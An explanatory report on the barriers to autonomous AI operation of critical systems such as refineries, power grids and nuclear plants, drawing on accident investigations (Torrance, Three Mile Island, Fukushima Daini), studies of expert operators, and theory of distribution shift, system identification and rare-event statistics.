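# Adaptation to unforeseen circumstances as a barrier to autonomous AI operation of critical systems

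## What does operating a critical system involve, and what is still left to people?

A critical system is a plant or network whose failure endangers people or cuts off an essential service, such as a power grid, a chemical plant or a water supply. Automatic controls run these systems most of the time. They work within a design envelope, the range of conditions for which engineers designed the system and its controls. When the system leaves that range, human operators take over. Researchers are now testing whether AI could do the operators' work too. How hard that would be depends on what the work involves, most of which can be shown with the example of a single plant.

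### The layers of control in one plant

The refinery at Torrance, California, makes gasoline in a fluid catalytic cracking unit. In the unit's reactor, heavy oil meets a hot powdered catalyst and breaks into lighter molecules, leaving a coating of coke on the powder. The powder then flows to a second vessel, the regenerator, where air burns off the coke before the powder returns to the reactor. Two slide valves control the flow of catalyst between the vessels. They also keep oil vapour away from air, because a mixture of the two can explode. Such a mixture exploded at the refinery in February 2015. *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), describes how the unit works.

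A chemical plant may have thousands of control loops, which engineers arrange in layers by speed. *Economic plantwide control* (Skogestad, 2017) lists regulatory control (seconds), supervisory control (minutes), local optimisation (an hour), site-wide optimisation (a day) and scheduling (weeks).

At the lowest layer of control, each feedback loop holds one variable, such as a temperature or a liquid level, at a setpoint. A sensor measures the variable, and a controller moves a valve to reduce the error, which is the gap between setpoint and measurement. A common rule is u = K(e + (1/τ)∫e dt), where e is the error, u is the correction to the valve, and K and τ are numbers that an engineer tunes for normal running. The first term corrects the current error, and the integral corrects error that persists. The rule does not take the cause of the error into account. Because K and τ are tuned for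 normal running, the loop's performance depends on the plant staying close to those conditions, the sensor reading accurately and the valve moving.

Model predictive control sits above the loops. It uses a mathematical model of the process to predict how the plant will respond to adjustments over the coming minutes or hours, picks those that best meet the targets without crossing a limit, passes them down as new setpoints, and soon repeats the calculation. The next layer up, real-time optimisation, looks for the most profitable operating point. An article in Control Global (2011) describes the task as minimising a cost J (equivalent to maximising a profit P = −J) subject to limits on flows, pressures, temperatures and compositions. Both layers depend on the quality of their models. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi,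 2026) notes that their handling of limits holds only while the process model remains valid, and the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) described modelling, including maintaining models over the years, as the bottleneck for this class of techniques.

An alarm alerts a person when a measurement crosses a threshold, but leaves the correction to that person. This assumes that the person can tell what the alarm means and has time to act. That assumption failed at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, includes in its summary of causes an excessive number of alarms, which made the operators' response less effective, and screens that gave no overview of the process.

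The last layer is the safety-instrumented system, separate equipment that trips the plant (forces it into a safe state) when a measurement crosses a hard limit. It is the only layer meant for abnormal operation, but it too depends on foresight. Someone must have chosen the right variable and the right limit, and the state the trip forces the plant into must actually be safe.

### What the controls leave over

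The process industries use the term abnormal situation management for the work that falls between the layers that optimise a plant and the layer that trips it, or shuts it down automatically. Operators must notice that the plant has left its design envelope, find the cause, and then correct it or shut down in good order. JPT, the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, says the aim is to bring the process back to normal before the safety systems engage. It quotes the ASM Consortium, an industry group, which defines an abnormal situation as a disturbance that the control system cannot cope with, "requiring a human to intervene". AIChE's *abnormal situation*, an entry in the glossary of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, gives nearly the same definition but does not mention a human. The consortium's definition thus includes a division of labour that AI developers would like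 to change.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic account of that division. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that a designer who regards operators as unreliable, and tries to eliminate them, still leaves them the tasks that the designer "cannot think how to automate". Automation takes whatever engineers can specify in advance. What remains is an arbitrary collection of tasks with no logic of its own, and it contains the hardest work in the plant, because something has usually gone wrong by the time a person has to step in. Written procedures do not fill the hole. They cannot cover every possibility, so managers expect operators to notice where a procedure stops fitting and to supply the missing part themselves. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then to put them in the system "to provide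 intelligence". (She also warned that operators lose their skill when they rarely use it.)

This has changed less in four decades than one might expect. *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes today's industrial controllers as devices that carry out a largely fixed task, with AI added at the edges to inspect products or help engineers write control programs. According to Alhazmi, when automation does act outside the design envelope, it follows protective logic that engineers prepared offline for one particular event. He attributes the delay to the difference between holding a setpoint, which reduces to a formula whose behaviour engineers can prove, and handling an abnormal situation, which takes a chain of diagnoses and decisions based on incomplete and contradictory measurements.

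### Four kinds of trouble

"Abnormal" covers four kinds of trouble, which place very different demands on whoever handles them. Three of the four occurred in the week of the Torrance explosion.

Engineers plan for some rare events. The Torrance unit had an expander, a kind of turbine driven by hot gas from the regenerator. Catalyst dust had built up unevenly on its blades, and at 12:50 p.m. on 16 February 2015 its vibration reached a set limit. The control system closed both slide valves, stopped the oil feed, shut down the expander and the air blower, and let steam into the reactor, all without a human decision. ExxonMobil, which then owned the refinery, called the resulting idle state Safe Park. Automation can handle an event like this even if it happens only once in several years, because engineers anticipated it and specified the response.

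Drift is a gradual change in a system or its surroundings that makes earlier knowledge of it wrong. In Safe Park, a closed slide valve should hold a plug of catalyst above it to keep oil vapour and air apart. One of the two slide valves had eroded over six years of operation, so although it closed on command, the catalyst leaked through within minutes. Drift can be hard to see from the control room. One reason, according to Bainbridge, is that feedback loops compensate for a developing fault and so "camouflage" it until the trend is beyond control.

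A third kind of trouble is a new combination of known faults. With the catalyst seal gone, only the pressure of steam in the reactor held back the oil vapour in the next vessel, a distillation column. The crew wanted to open the expander for inspection, and managers reused a special procedure that had worked in the same situation in 2012 and allowed a steam flow as low as 2,000 pounds per hour. On the morning of 18 February, steam was escaping where the maintenance workers had to stand, so a supervisor had the main steam flow cut from about 20,000 to about 7,500 pounds per hour, well above the written minimum. But a leaking heat-exchanger tube had raised the pressure in the column above its usual level, and vapour now flowed backwards through the worn valve. The vapour reached the electrostatic precipitator, a dust filter that makes sparks in normal use, and met air from fans running for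 a separate repair. The filter exploded at 8:48 a.m. Worn valves, leaking tubes and low steam flows are all familiar to refinery engineers, but nobody had worked out what the three would do together.

The rarest events are those of an unknown kind, whose mechanism is new to the people who built and run the plant. One occurred in September 1944 at the B Reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, the first full-scale plutonium reactor. Hours after start-up, its power fell away with no fault in the equipment, then recovered some hours later. Physicists at the site traced the effect to xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons far more strongly than anyone had known. Loading fuel into spare channels, which the builder DuPont had included as a margin, overcame the effect. As Bainbridge put it, "unknown faults cannot be simulated", so neither a simulator nor a list of faults could have provided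 the answer.

For AI, an unforeseen event is an unknown kind of event, or a new combination of events, that the designers did not plan for and that is not covered by the procedures or the model's training data. Drift often creates the conditions for such an event, as the wear on the valve did.

### Why a safe halt makes autonomy easier

An automatic system does not need to understand a problem if it can stop and wait for someone who does. A safe halt is a state in which a system can wait without danger until help comes, and official scales of autonomy depend on it. Alhazmi explains that in the scale for road vehicles published by the engineering body SAE International, high automation begins where the vehicle itself performs the fallback to a condition of minimal risk. Below that level, a person has to do it. On railways, regulators can certify trains without staff where the fallback is to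 stop the train, and driverless metros run at scale on that basis. When a metro train meets something unforeseen, it can stop without diagnosing the problem, and passengers are delayed while a technician finds the cause.

Bainbridge made the same distinction in 1983. She wrote that the straightforward solution is to shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap, and that the difficult cases are processes that someone has to stabilise instead, such as an aircraft in flight. A chemical plant falls in between. It can be shut down, but this loses production, and accidents are concentrated in shutdown and start-up. The idle state is not always safe either. The Torrance unit exploded almost two days after its automatic controls had put it into Safe Park, with oil still in the column and the dust filter still switched on. ExxonMobil had never established safe operating limits for that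 state or specified when the crew should leave it and shut the unit down completely.

Managers also hesitate to stop a unit because of the money at stake. After the explosion, the refinery ran at limited capacity for more than a year, which cost California's drivers an estimated $2.4 billion (CSB, 2017). An orderly shutdown would have cost far less, but the figure gives an idea of how much depends on one such unit. At Milford Haven, too, HSE counted attempts to keep the unit running among the causes.

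Unlike a car, a power grid has no safe stopped state. Generation has to match consumption from second to second, so stopping the grid causes the blackout its operators are there to prevent, and restarting it can take many hours. Shutting off a city's water supply also causes harm, though more slowly. An autonomous controller for such systems must keep them running while it deals with a problem, which is much harder than recognizing when to stop.

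Speed is seldom the obstacle to autonomous operation. Bainbridge held that only a reliable automatic response can handle failures that develop within seconds, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. People are left with the slower problems, and the Torrance crew, for example, had most of two days to respond.

### The AI in question

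Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights a little each time to improve the output. After release, the weights usually stay fixed. A human operator who works through a bad night shift learns something about the plant, but a model with fixed weights retains nothing from that night unless someone puts a record of it into the model's input.

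In reinforcement learning, a neural network tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each result, and comes to favour the actions that bring the highest rewards. Researchers have trained controllers this way to shape the hot plasma in experimental fusion reactors. A large language model instead learns by predicting what comes next in enormous quantities of text, and it picks up a good deal of general knowledge on the way, including some chemistry and control engineering. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Alhazmi had reasoning models manage abnormal situations at a simulated chemical plant.

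An agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools over many steps. In a small demonstration, Liu and colleagues had an agent write a control program for a miniature sorting line, install it on a small computer and start it. Coloured lights stood in for the conveyor motor, the sensor and the robot arm. Once the program was running, ordinary fixed logic drove the parts, because Liu and colleagues consider direct control by an agent too risky.

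For critical systems, this raises the question of why AI has such difficulty adapting to unforeseen events when automatic controllers perform so well inside the design envelope. It also raises the question of whether learning methods can supply that ability, especially the part that comes from accumulated experience, the knowledge of a particular system that people gain by operating it. Alhazmi, who is optimistic about reasoning models, grants that an operator's familiarity with the specific plant matters most when the plant stops behaving like its model. At Torrance, for example, the CSB found that some of the hourly workers may have known that Safe Park normally ran with much more steam than the 2012 procedure allowed, but management did not include them when it chose the figure.

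## How do experienced operators handle events that no procedure covers?

Much of what experienced operators know goes unnoticed, as the hourly workers' knowledge may have at Torrance. Some of it is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not put into words or documents, so asking for it directly reveals little. Researchers instead interview people about emergencies they have handled, or watch them work through new ones in a simulator. The best-known interview study concerns fire commanders, who, like plant operators, have to act before they fully understand what is going on.

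### Recognition before choice

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) draws on interviews with 26 commanders who had an average of 23 years' experience. Each described an unusual emergency. The interviewers then went back over the story to find the decision points, the moments when the commander could have done something else. They found 156 decision points in 32 incidents. The commanders had made 78 percent of these decisions in less than a minute.

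At 127 of the 156 points, the commanders recognised the situation as a familiar type and did what usually works, without considering an alternative. They compared options at 18 points and had to devise a new course of action at 11. They rarely followed standard decision theory, in which a person lists the options, scores each one against several criteria and picks the best. Many did not feel that they had made a decision, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives.

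Klein and colleagues built the recognition-primed decision model from these accounts. A commander arriving at a fire notes what is at stake, what seems to be driving the fire, and cues such as the colour of the smoke, then matches these to a prototype, a general type of fire learned from many earlier ones. According to *Command decisions* (Tissington, 2004), this recognition provides expectancies, plausible goals, relevant cues and typical actions. The commander considers the most typical action first, often by imagining how it would go in this particular place, and orders it if it looks workable. If it has a flaw, the commander adjusts it or moves to the next most typical action. Because the commander considers options one at a time, there is nearly always an action ready to take.

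One of the incidents was the rescue of a semi-conscious woman who was hanging face down from the supports of a highway sign. The commander thought first of the standard harness, but it fastens from the front, and he could see that turning her over would endanger her and his crew. A standard rescue strap had the same drawback. Then he remembered the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens from behind, and he called for one. He had considered all three options in less than a minute. But the belt was sized for a sturdy firefighter in a thick coat, and the woman slipped through it into the arms of another crew on a ladder below. He realised only afterwards that a simple rope would have been better. The method is fast and usually produces a workable option, but it can easily miss the best one.

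Expectations are also useful when they turn out wrong. Another officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house was getting very hot and strangely quiet. He didn't know why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues thought he had reacted to a mismatch with the usual pattern of a house fire, in which heat, noise and the effect of water go together.

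Some of these cues are hard to describe. At a fire in a plastics factory, firefighters reported that the roof felt spongy. All roofs can feel spongy to a beginner, so the commander went up to check and then ordered his men off. He had learned to tell a safe roof from an unsafe one by walking on both.

The study also found that commanders relied less on recognition and more on slower reasoning and outside help when an event as a whole was new to them. One fire, at an oil pumping station, burned for about a week and was unlike anything the local commanders had seen. They compared options or invented new ones at 12 of 22 decision points, against 17 of 134 in all the other incidents, and eventually called in consultants.

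The study relied on memory, and a few of the incidents were more than five years old. Klein and colleagues were interested in how commanders decide and did not score whether the decisions were right. The figures are good evidence that experts work by recognition, but they provide little evidence of how often recognition is correct.

### Where nuclear procedures ran out

A nuclear control room is a harder test of whether experience matters, because operators there must follow detailed emergency procedures step by step. In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) tested whether operators need only read and follow those procedures. They used training simulators at two plants and up to 11 crews from each, most with four or five members. The crews faced two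 kinds of emergency, a leak and a loss of cooling, which gave 38 runs to analyse.

In the leak scenarios, high-pressure reactor water escaped into the residual heat removal system, low-pressure equipment that cools the reactor after shutdown. A relief valve there sent water to a tank inside the containment building, and the tank burst, setting off radiation alarms. This looked to the crews like an ordinary leak inside containment, and the procedures led them to the instructions for one. Meanwhile, at the first plant, the pressure burst a pipe in another building. The only guidance on this was a step to find and isolate the leak.

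Eight of the 11 crews worked out that one fault explained the alarms in both buildings. Two diagnosed two separate leaks, and one reached only a vague diagnosis. All 11 studied the piping diagrams. One crew had missed the early alarm from the heat removal system, so it considered the pipes that could feed the burst tank, shut off the most likely one, and saw that the reactor was still losing pressure. It then searched the alarm printout and found the alarm it had missed.

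The crews had to stop the leak as well as find it. Ten thought of closing a valve, which might work. Six did so at once, and four waited, three of them because no procedure called for it. Several first checked how closing the valve would affect the rest of the plant, or whether they could reopen it.

At the second plant, Roth and colleagues timed the events so that the procedures could not lead eight of the nine crews analysed to the right instructions. Five of the nine still realised early that this was no ordinary leak, because the reactor was losing water quickly but pressure and humidity in containment had risen too little. Like the officer in the quiet house, they noticed that a sign they expected was missing. All nine crews eventually traced the problem to the heat removal system.

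Crews also had to know what the instructions were for. At one step they had to check whether steam generator pressure was "stable or increasing", because a broken steam line makes it fall. But the crews were cooling the plant down, which also lowers the pressure. Answering "no", though literally correct, would have sent them back to the start of the procedure. Five of the six crews in this position answered "yes", in line with their training, and moved on.

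The crews were less successful when the procedures left them to choose between risks. In one loss-of-cooling scenario, they had switched off the automatic start of emergency water injection, as instructed. The procedures included a caution that they might have to start it by hand if conditions degraded. Most did not realise that the decision was theirs, and let conditions worsen until a definite instruction in the procedures applied. In every scenario, about one crew in ten had trouble finding the source of the problem. Understanding the plant clearly helped, but even licensed operators with years of training did not always understand it.

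### Four days at Fukushima Daini

The staff of Fukushima Daini, a nuclear power station on Japan's Pacific coast, faced a real emergency in March 2011. All four reactors shut down automatically at 14:48 on 11 March because of an earthquake. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, and at Daini, pumps and heat exchangers in buildings by the shore transferred that heat to the sea. Less than an hour after the earthquake, a tsunami broke open the equipment hatches of most of these buildings and flooded them.

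The superintendent, Naohiro Masuda, wrote in *East Japan Earthquake on March 11, 2011 and Emergency Response at Fukushima* (2014) that only one power panel for the cooling systems survived, in a building that belonged to Unit 3. Units 1, 2 and 4 had lost their normal means of removing heat. The site still had electricity because one outside line kept supplying it after the earthquake cut another, according to TEPCO's *Chronology of Main Events at Fukushima Daini Nuclear Power Station Unit 1*. The staff had to get that electricity to the shore and find pumps it could run.

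The operators could keep the cores covered with water for a while. At Unit 1, they used a pump driven by the reactor's own steam and then an alternative water supply. Around midnight, staff went out to inspect the equipment, walking in the dark among debris and open holes while tsunami warnings were still in force. The emergency centre then decided to concentrate on one of the cooling systems, replace its flooded motors, and power it from any source that still worked.

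On 12 March, staff at the site and head office looked for motors, cable, transformers and generator trucks. A military cargo plane brought motors from Toshiba, and trucks brought others from another TEPCO nuclear station. The next day, about 200 people laid 9 kilometres of temporary cable from the surviving panel at Unit 3, a panel in the radioactive-waste building and the generator trucks. This job would normally take 20 people more than a month. Unit 1's cooling started again at 1:24 a.m. on 14 March, and by 7:15 a.m. on 15 March all four reactors were in cold shutdown, less than four days after the earthquake.

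Everyone involved had to work out the repair as they went, which meant knowing which buildings still had live panels, where a cable could run between them, which motor would fit which pump, and who might have another motor. Outside contractors could not reach the site, so TEPCO's own staff did most of the work, including jobs they did not normally do. Since then, the station has formed teams that practise replacing motors, overhauling pumps, connecting cables and clearing debris once or twice a month. Masuda compares this to having a spare tyre, the tools and someone who can fit it, instead of trying to build a car that never has a flat.

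Luck played a part too. If the outside line or the panel at Unit 3 had failed, the staff would have had far less to work with. The tsunami also came on a Friday afternoon, when many people were at work, and about 500 people took part in the response. Masuda's lessons include how to assemble enough staff at night or on a weekend.

### When experience misleads

Experience can also make an emergency worse. On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, and the reactor shut down. A relief valve opened on the pressuriser, the tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure, and stuck open. A light on the control panel made the valve appear closed because it showed only the electrical signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position. As water escaped, emergency pumps started automatically to replace it.

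The reactor was losing water, but steam forming inside it pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the level there rose. The operators had learned in training never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because without a cushion of steam the pressure is hard to control. Within minutes, they cut back the emergency water. More than two hours passed before someone who had just arrived in the control room had a backup valve closed. By then the top of the core was uncovered, and about half of the core eventually melted.

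In Klein's model, the operators matched the rising level to a familiar problem, too much water, and took the typical action. The falling pressure did not fit, but they trusted the level. Fifteen years later, Roth and colleagues included a similar fault in their loss-of-cooling scenarios, a relief valve that leaked although its indicator read closed. Most crews found the leak, but two of them at first attributed the symptoms to their own cooling of the plant and decided against starting emergency injection.

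A second person's view also helped in the simulator. In the first leak scenario, three crews replaced an implausible explanation with a better one, and each time the better one came from someone other than the person who had proposed the first. Roth and colleagues note that this fits earlier research, in which people were poor at correcting their own first diagnosis.

Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust expert intuition. Klein, who admired it, and Daniel Kahneman, who was known for documenting its errors, wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together to find out where they differed. They concluded that intuition is likely to be sound if the environment is regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and if the person has had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. How confident the person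 feels is not a reliable sign. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise exists but develops only under specific conditions.

House fires meet both conditions, because they behave regularly and commanders get practice with quick feedback. Commanders see hundreds of fires, and if the water is hitting the seat of the fire, the smoke should begin to turn white in 30 to 60 seconds. Rare emergencies at a plant meet only the first condition. The physics is as regular in an emergency as in normal operation, but an operator may never see a serious leak in an entire career. Simulators give practice and feedback, but only on foreseen faults. At Three Mile Island, the training rule about the pressuriser was sound for the conditions in which the operators had learned it, but they had no experience that showed them where it stopped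 applying.

Knowledge of a system's parts carries over to a new emergency. Few people at Daini had probably seen anything like the flooded pump buildings before, but they knew motors, cables and power panels well. The simulator crews knew how the pipes connected and could use that knowledge to infer a leak they had never encountered. Experience seems to help in unforeseen events mainly because people can separate and recombine pieces of what they know, and less because they remember a similar case.

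### What an AI system would need

To match this, an AI system would need at least four things:

- A causal model of the plant, with which it can trace a fault from one system into another and notice when an expected symptom is absent. This is the part for which there is early evidence from software. Before the 1994 study, members of the same research project ran the two leak scenarios on an AI program called the Cognitive Environment Simulation. It detected disturbances sooner than human crews and followed their implications more thoroughly. (The human crews in that comparison were pairs of training instructors, with only one pair for each event, and the developers did not get the program to follow emergency procedures as well before the project's time ran out.)

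- Knowledge of the plant's quirks, such as a worn valve, an indicator light that shows only a signal, or a reading that crews call "stable" while it falls. Some of this is in maintenance records and training notes. The rest is tacit, as it often is in chip factories too, and a system could get it only from the people who have it or from its own time at the plant.

- Physical means to improvise. A controller at Daini could have sent perfect commands to the pumps by the shore without effect, since the motors were under water. The repair took trucks, cable and hundreds of hands, and Masuda's list of equipment to keep on site includes bulldozers, cranes, mobile lifters and tools for cable ends. A system that can operate only valves and breakers is limited to the actions that its designers wired up.

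- People to call on. In the first leak scenario, five crews telephoned an operator in the other building to look for the leak before any procedure told them to, and Daini's staff needed a manufacturer, another power station and the military. An AI system would need contacts who answer and who are willing to act on its requests. It would also need someone to question its diagnosis, preferably someone who had not helped to make it. A second copy of the same model might simply repeat the mistake.

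## Why do trained systems fail in conditions they have not seen?

A neural network learns only from its training examples, and training does not check how it would respond to readings unlike them. Operators who know how a plant's pipes connect, by contrast, can diagnose a kind of leak they have never seen. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained and those in which it is used, and an unforeseen event is an extreme case.

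### What a low error rate guarantees

Suppose two models classify a reactor as healthy or faulty from its temperature, which never rises above 400 degrees in the training data. Both models are always correct up to 400 degrees, but they give opposite answers above it. If an emergency takes the reactor above 400 degrees, one model may be right every time and the other wrong every time, and engineers cannot tell which from the training data.

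Machine learning theory guarantees that a model's error rate on a large enough set of fresh examples will be close to its error rate in use, but only when those examples and the cases the model is used on come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case is as likely in one as in the other. The standard proof relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which, according to *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018), does not hold across two different distributions.

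Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what else has to be true for a model to do well after a shift. They compare a source domain S, where the model learned, with a target domain T, where people use it. For any model h from a given family of models, they proved that with high probability

E_T(h) ≤ E_S(h) + ½D + C + λ

Here E_T(h) is the model's error rate in the target domain, which engineers want to know, and E_S(h) is its error rate in the source domain, which they can measure.

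D measures how far apart the two domains are for this family of models. Any two models in the family disagree at some rate in S and at some rate in T, and ½D is the largest gap between those two rates across all pairs. The two reactor models agree below 400 degrees but always disagree above it. If the emergency keeps the reactor above 400 degrees, ½D is 1, its maximum, and the bound allows any error rate up to 100 percent.

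C allows for error in estimating D from samples. It equals 4√((2v log 2m + log(2/δ))/m), where m is the number of readings from each domain, v is the family's VC dimension (a measure of its flexibility), and 1 − δ is the confidence level. For a simple family with v = 10, at 95 percent confidence, C is about 0.57 with 10,000 readings and about 0.07 with a million. Modern neural networks are far more flexible, so the bound's numerical value is of little use for them. The bound is useful mainly for showing what a guarantee depends on.

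The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error in S and T that any single model in the family can achieve. Three Mile Island shows how λ can be large, because no rule based on the pressuriser level alone is right both in normal running and in the accident. A rule that also used the pressure could be right in both, so λ would be smaller for a family of models with both readings. If λ is large, making the two domains look alike doesn't help, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) also notes.

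The proof uses that best joint model, h*. The error of h in T is at most the error of h* in T plus the rate at which h and h* disagree there. Their disagreement rate in T is at most ½D higher than in S, by the definition of D. Their disagreement rate in S is at most the sum of their error rates there. Combining these bounds shows that the error of h in T is at most E_S(h) + ½D + λ.

For a planned change, such as a new feedstock, engineers can estimate how far apart the old and new domains are. They run the plant for a while, collect readings, and train a classifier to tell the new readings from the old. If the classifier succeeds easily, the domains are far apart. The engineers don't need to know which new readings came from a faulty plant, although they would need that to calculate λ.

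They cannot calculate D or λ for an unforeseen event, because they have no readings from T and do not know what T is. The theorem also assumes that the model can give the right answer, but a new kind of fault may need an answer that is not on the model's list. This does not prove that the model will fail, because the bound is only an upper limit. One of the two reactor models was right all along, but nobody could have known beforehand which one.

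### The trouble with steady operation

A good controller holds a plant's variables steady, so even from years of operating records, a model cannot learn how the plant responds to changes that never happened. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022) advises engineers who model a plant's dynamics to remove long steady stretches from the data, because they add no useful information. Adding more records can even make the model worse. According to *Subspace Identification with Multiple Data Records* (2017), the uninformative data in a single very large record swamp the informative data.

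Engineers call an input signal persistently exciting if it varies enough to pin down every coefficient of a model. With several inputs, they also have to vary independently. For example, suppose a reactor's controller raises the cooling-water flow by 1 percent whenever the feed rises by 1 percent, and lowers it in the same way. Let F be the percentage change in feed, W the percentage change in cooling water, and y the resulting temperature change in degrees. Two models could explain the records:

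- Model A: y = 3F − 2W
- Model B: y = 1.5F − 0.5W

| Situation | F | W | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the records | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| In the records | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| In the records | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Cooling pump weakens | 0 | −10 | +20 | +5 |

If the recorded temperature changes were −2, +1 and +2 degrees, both models would fit them perfectly. When the cooling pump weakens, model A predicts a rise of 20 degrees and model B predicts a rise of 5. If the plant trips at 15 degrees above normal, only model A predicts an emergency.

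Any two coefficients that add up to 1 would fit these records, and a million more rows of the same kind would not narrow the choice. The difference F − W is always zero, so its effect cannot be estimated from the records. A learning method therefore has to choose by some other criterion. Many methods favor small coefficients, which here gives y = 0.5F + 0.5W. That model also fits perfectly, but it predicts that losing cooling water will cool the reactor by 5 degrees.

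*A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) describes modelling a real oil well using only historical records, mostly of steady operation. Several models did about equally well on the validation data. The data for the dynamics covered only a narrow range of pressures, about 75 to 80 kilograms-force per square centimetre. The modellers made more progress by averaging steady stretches from many other operating points, which showed where the well settles, though not how it gets there.

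To get better data, engineers usually have to disturb the plant on purpose. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (Bitmead, 2025) describes a case of this at a sugar mill in Queensland in the mid-1990s. Shredded cane fell down a chute and past a flap into the rollers that crushed it. One control loop sped up the mill when the chute got too full. Another closed the flap when the torque on the mill got too high, because engineers reasoned that less cane would mean less torque. Both loops worked adequately for many years.

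The team added random signals to both controls, up to 30 percent of full scale for the speed and 20 percent for the flap, because the constant variation in the cane would have hidden the effect of anything smaller. In the models they fitted to the results, the flap repeatedly had almost no effect on torque. To convince the mill's engineers, they switched off the feedback, moved the flap and waited about eight minutes. The chute filled up, but the torque did not change noticeably.

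The old control loops had worked because of an interaction that nobody intended. When the chute got too full, one loop sped up the mill. This lowered the torque, so the other loop opened the flap, which emptied the chute. In ordinary records, the flap and the torque would have moved together because the controller adjusted the flap in response to the torque. A learning program could easily have concluded that the flap was affecting the torque. Experience at the plant had not corrected the engineers' mistake either.

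The first controller the team designed from the new data performed poorly. The old, slow control loops had been running during the experiment, so the resulting model was wrong about faster movements. The team had to repeat the experiment with a faster controller. Data recorded under one controller may not reflect how the plant will behave under another, so installing a learned AI controller is itself a distribution shift.

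A sugar mill can tolerate such experiments. In an emergency, the responses that matter most are those near or beyond the edge of the design envelope, where the operators of a reactor or a power grid have good reason not to experiment, so engineers use simulated events instead. However, van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2019) proved in *Data informativity* that engineers can solve some control problems with data too poor to identify the plant, though other problems require data that identify it. In the reactor example, either model is good enough as long as the feed and the cooling water keep moving together.

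Gaps in the records are more dangerous when a program uses those records to choose actions. In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns from past records instead of trying actions itself, so it has to estimate the value of actions that no operator took. It then picks the action with the highest estimate, which is likely to be an overestimate. *HOFLON* (2025), on the start-up of chemical processes, warns that such a program can learn to exploit value that does not exist. Errors also build up while a controller is running, because each action changes the situation it faces next. *Improving Controller Generalization with Dimensionless Markov Decision Processes* (2025) lists poor resilience to disturbances absent from training among the main obstacles to using reinforcement learning in the real world.

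### Counting rare events

Even ideal records would contain few examples of rare events. If a certain kind of flood reaches a plant once in 100 years on average, 30 years of records have only about a 26 percent chance of including one.

The same shortage limits testing. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, its chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives a p of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, engineers can claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. To claim a rate below 1 in a million, they would need 3 million trials without a failure. If a plant has run for 30 years without a serious accident, they can claim only that the rate is below one in ten years, which is weak assurance if an accident could kill people.

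Operators can also use a plant's log to estimate how likely the next event is to be of a new type. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is the number of types that have occurred exactly once divided by the total number of events. If a log contains 200 abnormal events and 20 of them are the only one of their type, the chance that the next event will be of a new type is about 20/200, or 10 percent. This is because if we pick an event at random from the log, there is a 20 in 200 chance that none of the other 199 is of the same type, in which case it would have been new to anyone who knew only those.

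At that rate, there is about a 65 percent chance of at least one new type among the next ten events, even if the operators handled all 200 events well. Nobody can tell from the estimate what the new type will be or how much harm it will do. The estimate also depends on how finely people sort the events. If they file every leak under "leak", the log will have few one-offs, but a leak from the cooling system into another building might need a response that nobody has practised.

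Both calculations assume that events are independent and that conditions stay the same. But one day in a plant is much like the next, with the same feedstock, weather and worn parts. If conditions change only about once a month, 3,000 days without a failure amount to about 100 independent trials, and the system could still fail in up to 3 percent of the conditions it will meet. Conditions also drift over time, which weakens the evidence further. The slide valve at Torrance wore away over six years, so its good performance in the first year was poor evidence of how it would perform in the sixth.

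Events also come in clusters. A single storm may cause five faults of a type that the plant has never had before or since. That type then no longer counts as one seen only once, so the Good-Turing estimate comes out too low. One cause can also disable several safeguards at once, as the tsunami did when it flooded most of the pump buildings at Fukushima Daini. Multiplying the buildings' separate chances of flooding would have underestimated the risk of losing so many together.

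### How much performance drops

Researchers have measured how a shift affects fault diagnosis, often using the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that dates from 1993. In *Benchmarking Domain Adaptation for Chemical Processes on the Tennessee Eastman Process*, Montesuma, Mulas and colleagues (2023) built a test from simulations of the plant in six operating modes, which differ in how much of each of two products the plant makes. In each faulty simulation, one of 28 faults begins after 30 hours. A neural network has to identify the fault from 34 signals, and also recognise when the plant is healthy.

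Before testing any networks, Montesuma and colleagues measured the statistical distances between the modes. Mode 2, in which the plant makes nine times as much of one product as of the other, was the farthest from the rest. They expected it to be the hardest for a network trained in other modes, and it was. The distance term in Ben-David's bound would also lead one to expect this, but Montesuma and colleagues could measure the distances only because they had data from every mode.

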